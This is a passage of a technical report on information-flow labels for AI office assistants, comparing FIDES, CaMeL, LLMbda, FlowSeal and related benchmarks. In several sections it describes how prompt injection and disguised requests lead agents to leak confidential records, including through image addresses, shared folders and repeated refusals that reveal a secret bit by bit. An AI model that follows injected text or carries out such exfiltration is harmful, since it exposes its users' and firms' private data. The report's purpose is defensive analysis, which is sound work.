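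The tags were accurate in all 37 legitimate cases, most of which probably involved an app sending a location to Google to fetch a map. TaintDroid could not distinguish a map request from advertising, so the researchers did so by considering where the data went and whether the user had agreed. An assistant's policy check needs a rule for making the same decision before the message goes out. TaintDroid reported transmissions without blocking them, so the study doesn't show how much useful work blocking would have stopped.

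In *TaintDroid*, a 2014 follow-up, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues tested the 18 apps from the original group that were still available and would run. They found a leak that resembles misdelivery. Astrid, a to-do list app, sent contact details to outside servers when a user put a contact in a task's name. They thought this was unintentional.

TaintDroid follows only the instructions an app executes, so it misses implicit flows like the one in Fenton's program. Enck and colleagues called this a fundamental limitation. They argued that using implicit flows to avoid detection would be a sign of malice, and that analysing an app's code might reveal such flows. But they had chosen to track apps as they ran partly because many were closed-source, which made it infeasible to analyse their source code.

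Neither argument applies well to assistants. Tom learned from the routine reminder that the Harlow deal was still active, though nobody was trying to evade a check. A model also has no list of branches for an analyst to inspect.

### False alarms from implicit flows

Tracking implicit flows can produce far more warnings than anyone wants to read. King, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Implicit Flows*, tested a checker called JLift on code for authentication and cryptography. They marked passwords and keys as secret and outputs as public, and JLift raised an alarm wherever an output could reveal something about a secret. The counts in *Implicit Flows* imply this breakdown:

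| Kind of flow | Alarms | Real leaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit | 870 | 145 | 725 |
| Total | 887 | 162 | 725 |

A checker that ignored implicit flows would have raised no false alarms here, but it would have missed 145 of the 162 leaks. When the checker included implicit flows, someone had to investigate six alarms to find each real implicit leak.

Most of the false alarms arose from how Java handles errors. If an operation on a secret value fails, for instance because the value is missing, the program skips the instructions that follow. The checker therefore has to treat reaching those instructions as revealing something about the secret, even if the failure can never happen. A more precise analysis could remove some of these alarms. The proportions may also be unusual, because a login program has to behave differently when a password is wrong.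 These proportions do not predict a false-alarm rate for assistants, but they help explain why designers often settle for explicit secrecy.

### Which difficulties remain

The speed penalties need not worry a designer of assistants today. The builders' own measurements varied widely by task:

| System and task | Ordinary system | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos: typical web response with 1,000 stored sessions | 3.4 ms | 3.4 ms |
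| HiStar: scanning a 100 MB file for viruses | 18.7 s | 18.7 s |
| HiStar: building its own kernel | 4.7 s | 6.2 s |
| HiStar: starting and finishing a tiny program | 0.18 ms | 1.35 ms |
| Flume: wiki pages read per second | 33.2 | 18.8 |
| Flume: wiki edits per second | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| TaintDroid, later version: opening an app | 79 ms | 91 ms |

The Asbestos row of the table compares Asbestos with Apache, a standard web server, configured to start a new process for each request. A faster configuration of Apache took 1 ms but did not isolate requests from each other. The 2010 version of TaintDroid added 14 per cent to the running time of a processor-heavy test, and the later version added 32 per cent. Earlier whole-system trackers had made programs 2 to 20 times slower.

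Much of the slowdown came from how often the software had to check labels. Flume handled 753 system calls to display one wiki page, mostly to open the programming language's own modules, and it added between 35 and 286 microseconds to most of the calls it handled. An assistant needs a check only when it makes a tool call, and a language model can take seconds to produce one. Long labels also slowed Asbestos, which had about half of Apache's throughput with 10,000 stored sessions. Flume let programs group their release privileges, and its labels usually had fewer than five tags.

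Some problems came from the programming tools. Java's error handling caused most of King's false alarms, and TaintDroid could not run apps that brought their own machine-code libraries. According to *Laminar* (2009), programming languages could label individual variables but could not protect files or network connections. Operating systems could protect those but were inefficient at tracking data inside a program. *Laminar* combined the two approaches. Combining them doesn't solve the problem inside a language model, which has no variable that holds only the contract price.

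Assigning labels is still hard because offices lack the convenient sources of labels these systems had. Anything from a phone's location sensor is location data, and a row in the Asbestos database belonged to a known user. But where a firm stores its salary spreadsheet doesn't show that the file should be private.

Declassification was manageable when the trusted code only had to check something simple, such as whether a page belonged to the person requesting it. Deciding whether an employee should see one sentence from a legal memo is harder, because it depends on what the sentence says and why the employee needs it. Faster computers and smaller kernels do not help with that decision.

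Asbestos avoided label creep by keeping each user's data separate, which works for a website where most requests concern one person. An assistant could start a new context for each task, so that a personnel file Dana opened in the morning would not restrict her project emails in the afternoon. But her summary of the Harlow contract draws on both legal and sales files, and the assistant could not write it if those files were kept in separate contexts.

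## What can be proved when a language model handles the data

When Dana's assistant writes a summary from both the legal memo and the sales files, nobody can yet determine which file influenced which sentence. If an ordinary program adds two numbers, a tracker can record that the sum depends on those two numbers and nothing else. A language model computes every word from all the text in its context, and nobody can specify in advance how much each passage will affect the result. A sentence can depend on the memo without repeating any of it. For example, the model might leave out the delivery date because the memo described that date as doubtful.

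*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label tracking through language models as an open problem. For now, software can only assume that an output has the labels of everything the model read. If the labels list permitted readers, only people allowed to read every input may read the output. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents that tracks labels, still follows this rule. The available proofs therefore cover what the surrounding software lets a model do, not what the model will write.

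### The labelled agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. Its simplest version adds labels to the usual loop in which a model calls tools until the task is done. Every piece of data has a reader set and an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted. The user's request normally starts out trusted and public. The software then repeats these steps:

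1. It sends the context to the model. Whatever the model produces gets the context's label.
2. If the model produces a tool call, the software checks the call against the policy.
3. If the call fails the check, the software refuses it. Otherwise it runs the tool.
4. It labels the tool's result with the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read.
5. It adds the result to the context, whose new label is the join of its old label and the result's.

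The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call. In the mathematical version, a refusal also ends the task, but the working version returns the refusal to the model so that it can try something else.

Suppose Dana's assistant reads the Harlow contract, the legal memo and a quotation that a supplier emailed to her. The context's label changes like this:

| Latest item in the context | Permitted readers | Integrity |
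|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Everyone | Trusted |
| Harlow contract | Dana, Tom, the lawyers | Trusted |
| Legal memo | Dana, the lawyers | Trusted |
| Supplier's quotation | Dana | Untrusted |

Only Dana is left in the last row because FIDES treats an email's sender and recipients as its readers, and the supplier may not read the contract or the memo. The default for the user's request is a weak point because the software would treat the contract price as public if Dana typed it into her request.

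### Two policies and what each misses

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential tool call, such as sending an email, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The permitted-reader policy allows data to go to a destination only if everyone who can read the data there is in its reader set.

With only the permitted-reader policy, a stranger's text can still control the assistant. It could make the assistant delete a file or send Tom a false delivery date, because neither action shows restricted data to anyone new. The policy does prevent the assistant from sending the contract price to the stranger.

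If the trusted-action policy were the only one in force, the assistant could email Tom the summary containing the lawyers' lowest price, as long as it had read only trusted files. Costa and colleagues compare this policy to robust declassification and reason that a release from a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. That assumption is generous for an office, since Dana intended to send Tom a summary but not the price. Costa and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that models misread users' intentions even when all the data is trusted.

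Enforcing both policies stops both kinds of failure, but one email from outside the firm then prevents the assistant from sending anything for the rest of the conversation. The basic loop also checks only tool calls and treats the final answer to the user as harmless, so an answer containing an image whose address carries the contract price would pass. Costa and colleagues note that the software can check final answers too, and a designer must do this to stop the leak.

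### Alex, Priya and Marco

Microsoft applied the permitted-reader policy to an accidental leak in an article from June 2026. Alex asks an assistant to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the assistant has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are:

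{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the result, so the assistant isn't allowed to send him a reply automatically. The software can ask Alex to approve the message instead. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could have sent the reply without asking Alex.

This works even if neither email contains an attack, and the software doesn't have to recognise a sales figure. But the same calculation blocks an automatic reply to Priya, even if Marco's email contained nothing she shouldn't see, because she isn't in {Alex} either.

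The result also depends on the order of events. If the assistant had answered Priya before opening Marco's email, the permitted readers would still have been Alex and Priya, so it could have sent her the reply. Using a fresh context for each email would allow both replies, and the reply to Marco could not contain the figures because the model would not have read them in that context.

### Explicit secrecy

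Costa and colleagues claim that this kind of loop satisfies explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls in one particular run on the firm's stored data. Let d₁ be the data at the start of that run, and d₂ any other version with the same public data but different secrets. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if *g*(d₁) and *g*(d₂) also have the same public data.

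A run that copies a secret price list onto a public page violates explicit secrecy, because changing the prices would change the page. Suppose instead that Dana asks the assistant to read the legal memo and post a standard closing notice in the project channel if the Harlow deal is dead. The wording of the notice doesn't depend on the memo, so posting it satisfies explicit secrecy, even though everyone in the channel learns that the deal is dead.

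Noninterference would count that as a leak, because it compares what the assistant would do under each version of the memo. Explicit secrecy applies the same tool calls to both versions, regardless of how the assistant chose them. Someone who can see which tools the assistant calls, and in what order, may therefore learn something about the secrets. Explicit secrecy also does not cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

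Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference because they thought it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the assistant had read something secret. Their basic loop is nearly as strict, because any message the model writes after reading the memo has the memo's label. The permitted-reader policy would therefore block even a lunch invitation to Tom. The difference matters more when the assistant sends text the model did not write, such as the closing notice.

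The formal definition is also limited because it treats the text the model puts into a tool call as part of *g*, and so as fixed. Taken literally, it would not cover a price that the model read in the memo and typed into an email. The loop does stop that email, because the price has the context's label, but this protection comes from the label rule and not from explicit secrecy as defined.

### Keeping restricted text out of the context

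The full version of FIDES reduces label creep by hiding some tool output from the model. If a result would tighten the context's label, the software stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. It can do this for each field separately, so the model might see an email's date while the body stays hidden. The model can still use the name in a later tool call, and the software then fills in the contents along with their original label.

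This would solve one of Dana's problems. If she opened a personnel file in the morning, its contents would stay in a variable, so she could email the project team in the afternoon. She still could not send Tom a summary of the legal memo, because the variable holding the summary would keep the memo's reader set.

Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. FIDES can send the text to a quarantined model, which cannot act because it has no tools, and put the answer in another variable. The model that plans the task never receives the text. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern.

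The software can also prevent the quarantined model from producing anything except a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a short list. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can allow the planning model to see a yes or no from an untrusted email while keeping the full text hidden.

Costa and colleagues use three mailbox tasks to show when an assistant needs each of these methods. They require the model to choose every tool call using only trusted inputs, and they assume that the emails are untrusted.

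**Forwarding.** The user asks the assistant to send the top three emails to someone on Slack, a workplace chat service. In the basic loop, the emails enter the context, so the rule forbids the message. With variables, the model requests the emails, receives a variable name and passes that name to the tool that sends the message, without needing to read the emails.

**Summarising.** The user instead wants to send a summary of the three emails. The planning model calls the quarantined model to write the summary and passes on the variable that holds it. One of the emails could still make the summary false or empty, but it could not change who receives the message.

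**Scheduling.** The user asks the assistant to check the three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. The planning model's next step now depends on what the emails contain. FIDES has the quarantined model answer yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model also extracts the meeting details into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar.

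Forwarding and summarising emails are data-independent tasks, meaning that at least one sequence of tool calls works whatever the emails contain. Scheduling is data-dependent, because the right actions depend on whether the inbox contains a meeting request. The rule forbids creating the calendar event, because the yes-or-no answer about whether there is a request comes from an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule to allow the event, because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack. But the event's details also come from the email, so its sender could choose the time and the guests. A firm might want a separate check on the guest list.

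Costa and colleagues counted the data-dependent tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks for testing assistants. Only 5 per cent of the office tasks were data-dependent, compared with 44 per cent of the banking tasks. Researchers wrote these tasks, so the shares may be quite different in real offices.

The version of FIDES that Costa's team tested created variables only for untrusted data, not confidential data, and it did not restrict the quarantined model to fixed types of answer. The tests therefore give little evidence about how well hidden variables would reduce creep in reader sets, or how often a yes-or-no answer would be enough.

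### How much twenty answers can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A six-digit sign-in code has one million possible values, or about 20 bits, so twenty such answers can identify any code (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If each answer is a choice from a list of eight, it can carry three bits, and seven answers are enough.

The type labels in FIDES don't add up these bits. The join of two yes-or-no labels is another yes-or-no label, so a context that contains twenty answers about a secret has the same type as a context that contains one. A policy that treats one answer as harmless would therefore treat all twenty as harmless. To prevent this, the software would have to keep a running total for each secret and carry it over between conversations.

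Even a strict limit on the total amount of information released wouldn't protect a one-bit secret, such as whether the Harlow deal has been called off or whether the firm plans to dismiss someone.

The argument that one bit is harmless works better for integrity than for confidentiality. A stranger who controls a yes-or-no answer can only choose between steps the planning model has already planned, and cannot add new instructions. An assistant's designers might therefore reasonably let it accept short answers from untrusted sources but not release short answers about confidential ones.

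### Writing the plan before reading the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a quarantined model too but settles the plan earlier. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, one model reads only the user's trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then runs the program and calls the tools. A simplified version of their example plan looks like this:

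```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The software stores two lists with every value, one of the sources it came from and one of who may read it. When the program reaches the last line, the software can check where `address` came from and apply a policy. Someone who posted a false address in the channel could change where the message goes, but could not add a step to the plan. A policy that requires trusted recipients would block the message, because the address came from a channel where other people can post.

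Keeping a separate record for each value also limits label creep. If Dana's plan reads the legal memo and a project schedule into two variables, a message that uses only the schedule doesn't get the memo's restrictions. A summary that the quarantined model writes from both still gets both sets of restrictions. The plan must also cover in advance whatever the task will need. The model that writes it can include alternatives for expected outcomes, but a fixed plan has no step for an unanticipated problem.

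A written plan makes implicit flows easier to handle. Denning's repair for Fenton's program requires a list of the program's branches. Software can produce that list for a short program, such as a written plan, but not for a language model.

*SPA* (2026) takes advantage of this by checking a plan with an extra label for the conditions that led to each step. If a step uses variables x₁ to xₙ, its label is the join of their labels and the condition's label:

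label of step = label of condition ⊔ label of x₁ ⊔ … ⊔ label of xₙ

In Dana's case, the decision to post the closing notice depends on the memo, so the notice gets the memo's label even though its text is public. *SPA*'s checker would reject a plan to post the notice where Tom could read it.

CaMeL's own tracking is less complete. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that this tracking has the same leak as Fenton's program, because CaMeL raises a variable's label only if the branch that sets the variable runs.

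They also found a leak in the retry code around CaMeL, which runs when a plan fails. This code has no labels, and whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret. A single refusal reveals one bit, but with unlimited retries a plan could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' addition, examines CaMeL's plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps and checks rules about their order, such as that approval must come before a certain action. If the plan could break a rule, the checker gives the planning model an example of how, and the model tries to repair the plan. The checker does not work out how many times a loop will repeat, so it may reject some safe plans. CaMeL still handles checks that depend on actual values or reader sets, which may not be known until the plan runs.

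### A noninterference theorem for agents

LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' alternative to CaMeL, is a small programming language that labels every value, as well as the conversation with the model. A program can open a temporary copy of the conversation, use it for one task, then discard it. Dana's assistant could read the personnel file in such a copy and then continue the original conversation, which would keep its old label. Only the result it brought back would have the file's label.

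They proved a form of noninterference for every program in this language, including programs that a model writes while the assistant is running, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem covers far more programs than one about a single fixed loop, but it doesn't provide a way to trace influence inside a model, so each response still gets the label of the whole conversation that produced it.

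Language models' outputs are random, so the theorem is stated in terms of probabilities. Suppose two starting points look the same to Tom and differ only in secrets he may not see. If every run finishes, each result Tom can see must have the same probability in both cases. The probabilities can differ only if some runs never finish, which includes runs that the software stops for breaking a rule.

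The difference between the two secrets is also limited. Half the sum of the differences in probability, taken over all the results Tom can see, is at most the average of the two rates at which runs fail to finish. If 2 per cent of runs fail to finish with one secret and 4 per cent with the other, the limit is 3 percentage points. Tom may learn more if he can also see that a run stopped. Like many theorems of this kind, this one does not rule out that leak, so an assistant that Tom can run repeatedly would still need a limit on the number of attempts.

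LLMbda has to stop some legitimate work to provide this guarantee. Whether a program adds a message to a public conversation may not depend on a secret, and LLMbda stops the run when the program tries to add such a message. LLMbda lets programs declare untrusted data trusted, and Garby and colleagues proved that this preserves the confidentiality guarantee.

### Earning a looser label

Some documents in a context turn out not to matter to the answer. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, found a way to remove their labels without having to trust a guess about influence:

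1. The model answers the question with all the documents in its context.
2. The software removes the documents with the most restrictive labels and measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer without them.
3. If the answer is still nearly as likely, the software runs the model again on the remaining documents.
4. It returns the new answer with the label of those remaining documents, and discards the original answer.

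The final step makes the method safe. If the software wrongly classifies the legal memo as irrelevant, the new answer may be worse, but it cannot contain anything from the memo because the model writes it without access to the memo. This holds even if a hostile document caused the error.

Siddiqui and colleagues wrote 40 short conversations with an assistant that searched the web, email or a calendar. In 20 of them, the assistant could answer correctly without the untrusted document, so a looser label was possible. Their method found the looser label in 17 of those 20 cases with a smaller model and in 19 with a larger one. On a harder test with pairs of news articles, the smaller model found the looser label in 57 per cent of the cases where one was possible. But 23 per cent of the labels it loosened on that test were too loose, meaning the software had removed an article needed for the correct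 answer.

That could be a serious problem for Dana. If the sales file gives a delivery date of 12 March and the legal memo says the date will slip, an answer written without the memo may give Tom the wrong date, even though it leaks nothing. The method also requires extra runs of the model, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker who adds distracting material can prevent the software from finding a looser label, which makes the assistant less useful but doesn't leak anything.

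A small implicit flow also remains. The new answer contains nothing from the memo, but the software used the memo to decide whether to leave it out. If Tom receives an automatic reply only when the memo makes no difference, he can infer from the reply that the memo probably doesn't contradict it.

A simpler method works when the audience is known at the start. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the software can search only for documents whose labels allow that audience to read them. Dana named Tom in her request, so the assistant could have used only files that both of them may read. The summary might be incomplete, but it could go to Tom without a prompt.

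*GIF* (2026) tries to measure a passage's influence directly. It makes small changes to the numbers that represent the passage inside the model and measures how much the probabilities of different outputs change. If they barely change, little information flows from the passage to the output. This could justify looser labels without rerunning the model on fewer documents. But the method measures only the effect of small changes to the existing text, so a low score does not rule out a large effect if the passage had said something quite different. Someone also has to decide how much flow is acceptable.

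### Models trained on restricted documents

All these methods assume that restricted text reaches the model through its context. But a firm can also fine-tune a model by training it further on the firm's own documents. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) that such a model can leak confidential training data to people who weren't allowed to see it. Under the safe rule, the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and everything the model writes get the join of the labels of all those documents. If a firm fine-tunes a model on legal files and sales files, only people allowed to read both sets may use it.

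Clearing the context doesn't remove this label, because the documents have already changed the weights. Permission changes are also harder to enforce. If Dana loses access to a file, a search tool can stop returning it to her the same day, but it is hard to remove the file's contents from a model trained on it.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proposes training methods that make a model's answers follow the firm's access rules. One method trains a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each group of documents and uses only the adapters that match a user's permissions. Each adapter then has its own label. This is manageable for a few departments, but ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,023 combinations of permissions.

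Separating the documents inside one set of weights is less promising. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from a model's general abilities without making the model worse. When different people are allowed to read different files, leaving those files out of training and letting the assistant search for them when someone asks is usually safer, because the software can then check each file's current permissions.

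## Experiments comparing the model's judgement with enforced labels

Dana's firm could let the model decide what Tom should see. The model can read the legal memo and look up who Tom is. Alternatively, ordinary code could decide from the labels, regardless of the memo's contents. Researchers have tested both arrangements, mostly in simulated offices, and the results depend heavily on the tasks and attacks they chose.

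### When the model decides

Tests of a model's judgement often start from contextual integrity, the idea that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting it came from. For example, the lawyers can tell Dana the lowest price they would accept, but she shouldn't repeat it to a supplier, even if no written rule forbids it.

*CI-Work* (2026) applies this idea to office assistants, using scenarios in which information moves in five directions, such as down the hierarchy or out of the firm. It measures separately how often a model breaks a norm and what share of the sensitive details it leaks. When GPT-5 had more material in its context, it broke norms more often but leaked a smaller share of the details. The smaller share is of little help to the lawyers, because their lowest price is a single detail. The effect of added context matters for workplace assistants generally,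 because they read more with every tool call.

Models may guard against leaks to outsiders more than leaks to colleagues. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in shared workspaces, a DeepSeek model refused to email the user's request to an outside address but saved a passphrase in a shared folder while working on the same underlying task. One category of prompt injection succeeded against GLM 5.3 Flash in 25 of 30 cases, counting leaks both inside and outside the organisation. The sample is small, but a shared folder is a sink that an office assistant routinely uses.

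An agent can also refuse a request correctly and still create a risk of a leak. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) describes two accounts-payable agents that both refuse an unauthorised payment. One checks for authorisation first, while the other reads the recipient's confidential record before refusing. Both would get the same score on a test of the final decision alone, but the second agent has the record in its context and could reveal it later.

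Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) report fuller figures in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. They gave an assistant one person's private records, such as a mental health diagnosis, and had someone else try to obtain them. The assistant ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and worked with ten simulated apps. They ran each of 105 scenarios three times, and another model judged what had leaked.

The first experiments tested five defences in which a language model decides whether a disclosure is acceptable. One is a prompt that requires the assistant to check who sent each request for information, ask the data's owner for consent and wait for a reply from the owner's own account. An earlier team had developed this prompt through an automated search against increasingly sophisticated attacks. With it, the assistant leaked only 1.9 per cent of the sensitive items under one of the older attacks and 3.0 per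 cent under another.

Shim and colleagues then devised three attacks in which ordinary-looking requests lead the assistant to reveal records without recognising that it is disclosing anything. With the same prompt, the assistant leaked between 43.8 and 75.6 per cent of the items under these attacks. The prompt set out a sensible procedure, but the model started it only if it recognised a request for information. Another round of automated search reduced leakage only slightly, to between 39.7 and 69.7 per cent. Under all three attacks, the assistant leaked less with a simpler prompt from an earlier stage of the search than with the strict procedure, so hardening the prompt against known attacks had not made it safer against these.

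GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.2 on the only new attack tested on all three. None of them was among the strongest models of 2026, so these rates probably overstate how much a leading assistant would leak.

### AgentDojo and FIDES

AgentDojo tests whether an agent can finish its user's task while reading text that an attacker has tampered with. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on a version with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. Each injection task gives the attacker a goal, such as inviting someone to the Slack workspace. Costa's team paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting and placed the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read.

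With GPT-4o, attacks against a plain agent succeeded 152 times. A defence that relied on the model's judgement, by asking it at the start to discard any tools it would not need, reduced this to 20. When code checked the labels, no attack succeeded against either the plain agent or FIDES.

Costa and colleagues say that almost all the attacks succeeded in the first result, which cannot be right. Each setting has at least 16 user tasks, so 36 injection tasks produce at least 576 pairs, and the 152 successes are about a quarter of that. The zeros also depend on manual review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 20 successes against the plain agent with checks and three against FIDES with checks. Some of these were calls the software had blocked, and others were actions the policy allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no guests.

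The most debatable exclusions were attacks that only changed the text of an answer, for instance by making the agent praise a particular destination. Costa's team didn't count these because they sent no data to the wrong reader and changed no tool call, although the user would still have received bad advice.

Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one injection task in AgentDojo targeted it. The zeros are less impressive as a result, because the labels matched the attacks in advance, which no firm could arrange for its own mail. The experiment was a reasonable way to test whether the checks work when the labels are right, but it could not test what happens when they are wrong.

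The other choice was to let an email or chat message go if all its recipients were permitted to read it, or if nothing untrusted had influenced the decision to send it. Under the second condition, the assistant can still accidentally send information from trusted files to the wrong people. The tests did not measure such mistakes, so the zeros are evidence only about attacks.

### What the checks cost

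Costa and colleagues also counted how many user tasks each agent finished when nobody was attacking it. Averaging their four settings equally gives these completion rates:

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 84% | 84% |
| Plain agent, with checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, no checks | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, with checks | 50% | 61% |

Adding checks to the plain agent halved the number of tasks it could complete. FIDES recovered some of that loss by keeping untrusted text in variables, where it would not taint the context. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1, which reasons at length before answering and made better use of the variables.

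With the checks off, these mechanisms lower the agent's performance by 23.7 percentage points with GPT-4o and 6.3 with o1, measured as the difference between the plain agent and FIDES. The paper gives the two figures in separate places and writes both as per cent. Its introduction quotes only the smaller one, without mentioning that it comes from o1. Because neither figure includes the effect of the checks, a firm deciding whether to adopt FIDES should compare the top and bottom rows of the table, which differ by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1.

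The loss was much smaller on office tasks, the setting most like Dana's. With o1, FIDES with checks finished 64.5 per cent of them, against 70 per cent for the plain agent. On Slack tasks the figures were 54.3 and 87.6 per cent. In the Slack and banking tasks, the agent more often has to read something untrusted and then decide what to do. In many banking tasks, for example, it has to open a file and follow the instructions inside, which the policy is designed to prevent.

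Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones should make fewer of the avoidable mistakes that Costa's team found. GPT-4o confused variable names and sometimes made an unnecessary call that tainted the context. But a better model cannot remove the refusals that the policy requires. Costa and colleagues classify about 75 per cent of the tasks, again averaged across the four settings, as having a sequence of tool calls that works whatever the untrusted data contains. Even with a perfect model, FIDES could reliably finish roughly that share at most, unless someone relaxed the policies.

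The agent also completed some tasks through lucky guesses. In one banking task, it had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Without reading the untrusted transaction descriptions, it decided that a large amount looked suspicious and changed the password, which AgentDojo counted as a success.

### An agent that remembers earlier requests

AgentDojo clears the agent's memory after each task, but an office assistant may save a supplier's bank details on Monday and use them on Tuesday. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests, where later requests depend on results from earlier ones. Their agent writes its whole plan before any tool runs, as CaMeL does. When it plans a later request, it sees a description of each stored result but not the contents, and each result's stored labels apply again when the plan uses it.

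They ran it on gpt-5.4-nano, so these are results from a 2026 model, though a small one:

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Original AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The remaining 0.2 per cent may be a scoring error, because it includes two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though the checker had rejected the plan.

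These figures suggest that label checks add little security for the amount of work they prevent. In the original test, four of 949 attacks succeeded without the checks. Adding them stopped those four attacks but reduced the share of work completed by 24 percentage points. Nearly all the protection came from planning first, because an attacker's text cannot add steps to a plan that the model wrote before reading that text. Similarly, when Costa and colleagues hid all untrusted text from the planning model and gave it no way to look, no attack succeeded even without checks, although the agent then finished fewer than half of the tasks.

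However, the attack in these tests is mainly an attempt to give the agent new instructions. An attacker can still change a value that a fixed plan will use, such as the account number on an invoice. An agent following a fixed plan can also send a confidential summary to the wrong colleague with no attacker involved. Labels are meant to catch both problems, but the benchmark rarely tests for either. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark is also a weak test of attacks that are stored in memory and take effect during a later request. When they let the planning model see stored contents, attacks still succeeded only 0.6 per cent of the time.

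The large loss of utility comes partly from a strict policy. The checker rejected 53 per cent of the plans in the original test, typically because a plan passed the output of an untrusted tool to an action that required trusted input. For most actions in Costa's tests, the trust check covered the decision to make the call but not the contents of its arguments, so an agent could forward an untrusted email if the user had asked it to. A firm choosing between these rules has to decide how often its assistant may use details supplied by outsiders, such as account numbers.

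Girrens and Wang's agent failed nearly half of the original tasks with the checks off. They didn't report results for a plain agent on the same model, so it is unclear how many of those failures came from planning in advance and how many from using a small model.

When a request needed a result stored by an earlier one, the agent retrieved it from memory 95.4 per cent of the time without checks and 89.9 per cent with them. Labels that persist between conversations therefore seem practical, at least when the stored results have clear descriptions.

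### FlowSeal and the model inside the check

Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal to take the decision away from the model that the attacker is talking to. Before the assistant starts work, someone registers the sensitive records, either by hand or from existing file permissions, along with their owners and the people allowed to receive them. A piece of ordinary code called the interceptor then handles every tool call:

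1. If the assistant reads something, the interceptor scans the result for registered records and notes which ones it contains.
2. If the assistant tries to write or share something, the interceptor identifies the recipient. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to those on a blocklist.
3. For anyone else, it checks whether the assistant may be carrying records that this recipient isn't authorised to receive. If there are none, the message goes out.
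4. Otherwise, a separate language model receives those records and the proposed message. It answers with one word, safe or blocked.

If the answer is blocked, the assistant can rewrite the message or ask the owner of the records for consent. The separate model never receives the conversation, so an attacker cannot send it arguments directly.

Shim and colleagues prove that, under this design, the assistant can never write content derived from a protected record to an unauthorised outside recipient unless the separate model wrongly outputs "safe". This follows because once the assistant has read a protected record, everything it writes has a label too restrictive for an outside recipient. Only a declassification can then let the message through, and the separate model decides whether to grant it. The theorem therefore guarantees that the check takes place, but not that its result is correct.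 In their conclusion, they leave out the exception and describe the system as formally guaranteeing that sensitive records cannot reach unauthorised destinations.

The pseudocode may have a second gap. When an owner consents to release a record, the recipient becomes trusted for that record, but the pseudocode allows any message to a trusted recipient without checking which records it contains. Unless the real software makes that check, Dana's consent to send Tom one file could also let him receive others.

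FlowSeal leaked far less than the prompts did. It leaked 0.5 per cent of the items under the attack that had made the strict procedure leak 52.2 per cent. On the other two new attacks, leakage fell from 75.6 to 2.3 per cent and from 43.8 to 2.2 per cent. Across all the attacks, including scenarios adapted from two other benchmarks, FlowSeal's leakage ranged from 0 to 3.3 per cent. It finished 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks. The best prompt, the simple early one, finished 75.9 per cent but leaked up to 54.7 per cent under the new attacks.

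It would be easy to credit the labels with all of this. But the team also tried replacing the separate model with a fixed answer, which shows how much the system depends on it:

| What happens to a doubtful message | Items leaked, one attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The separate model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| The interceptor always blocks it | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| The interceptor always sends it | 24.9% | 79.4% |

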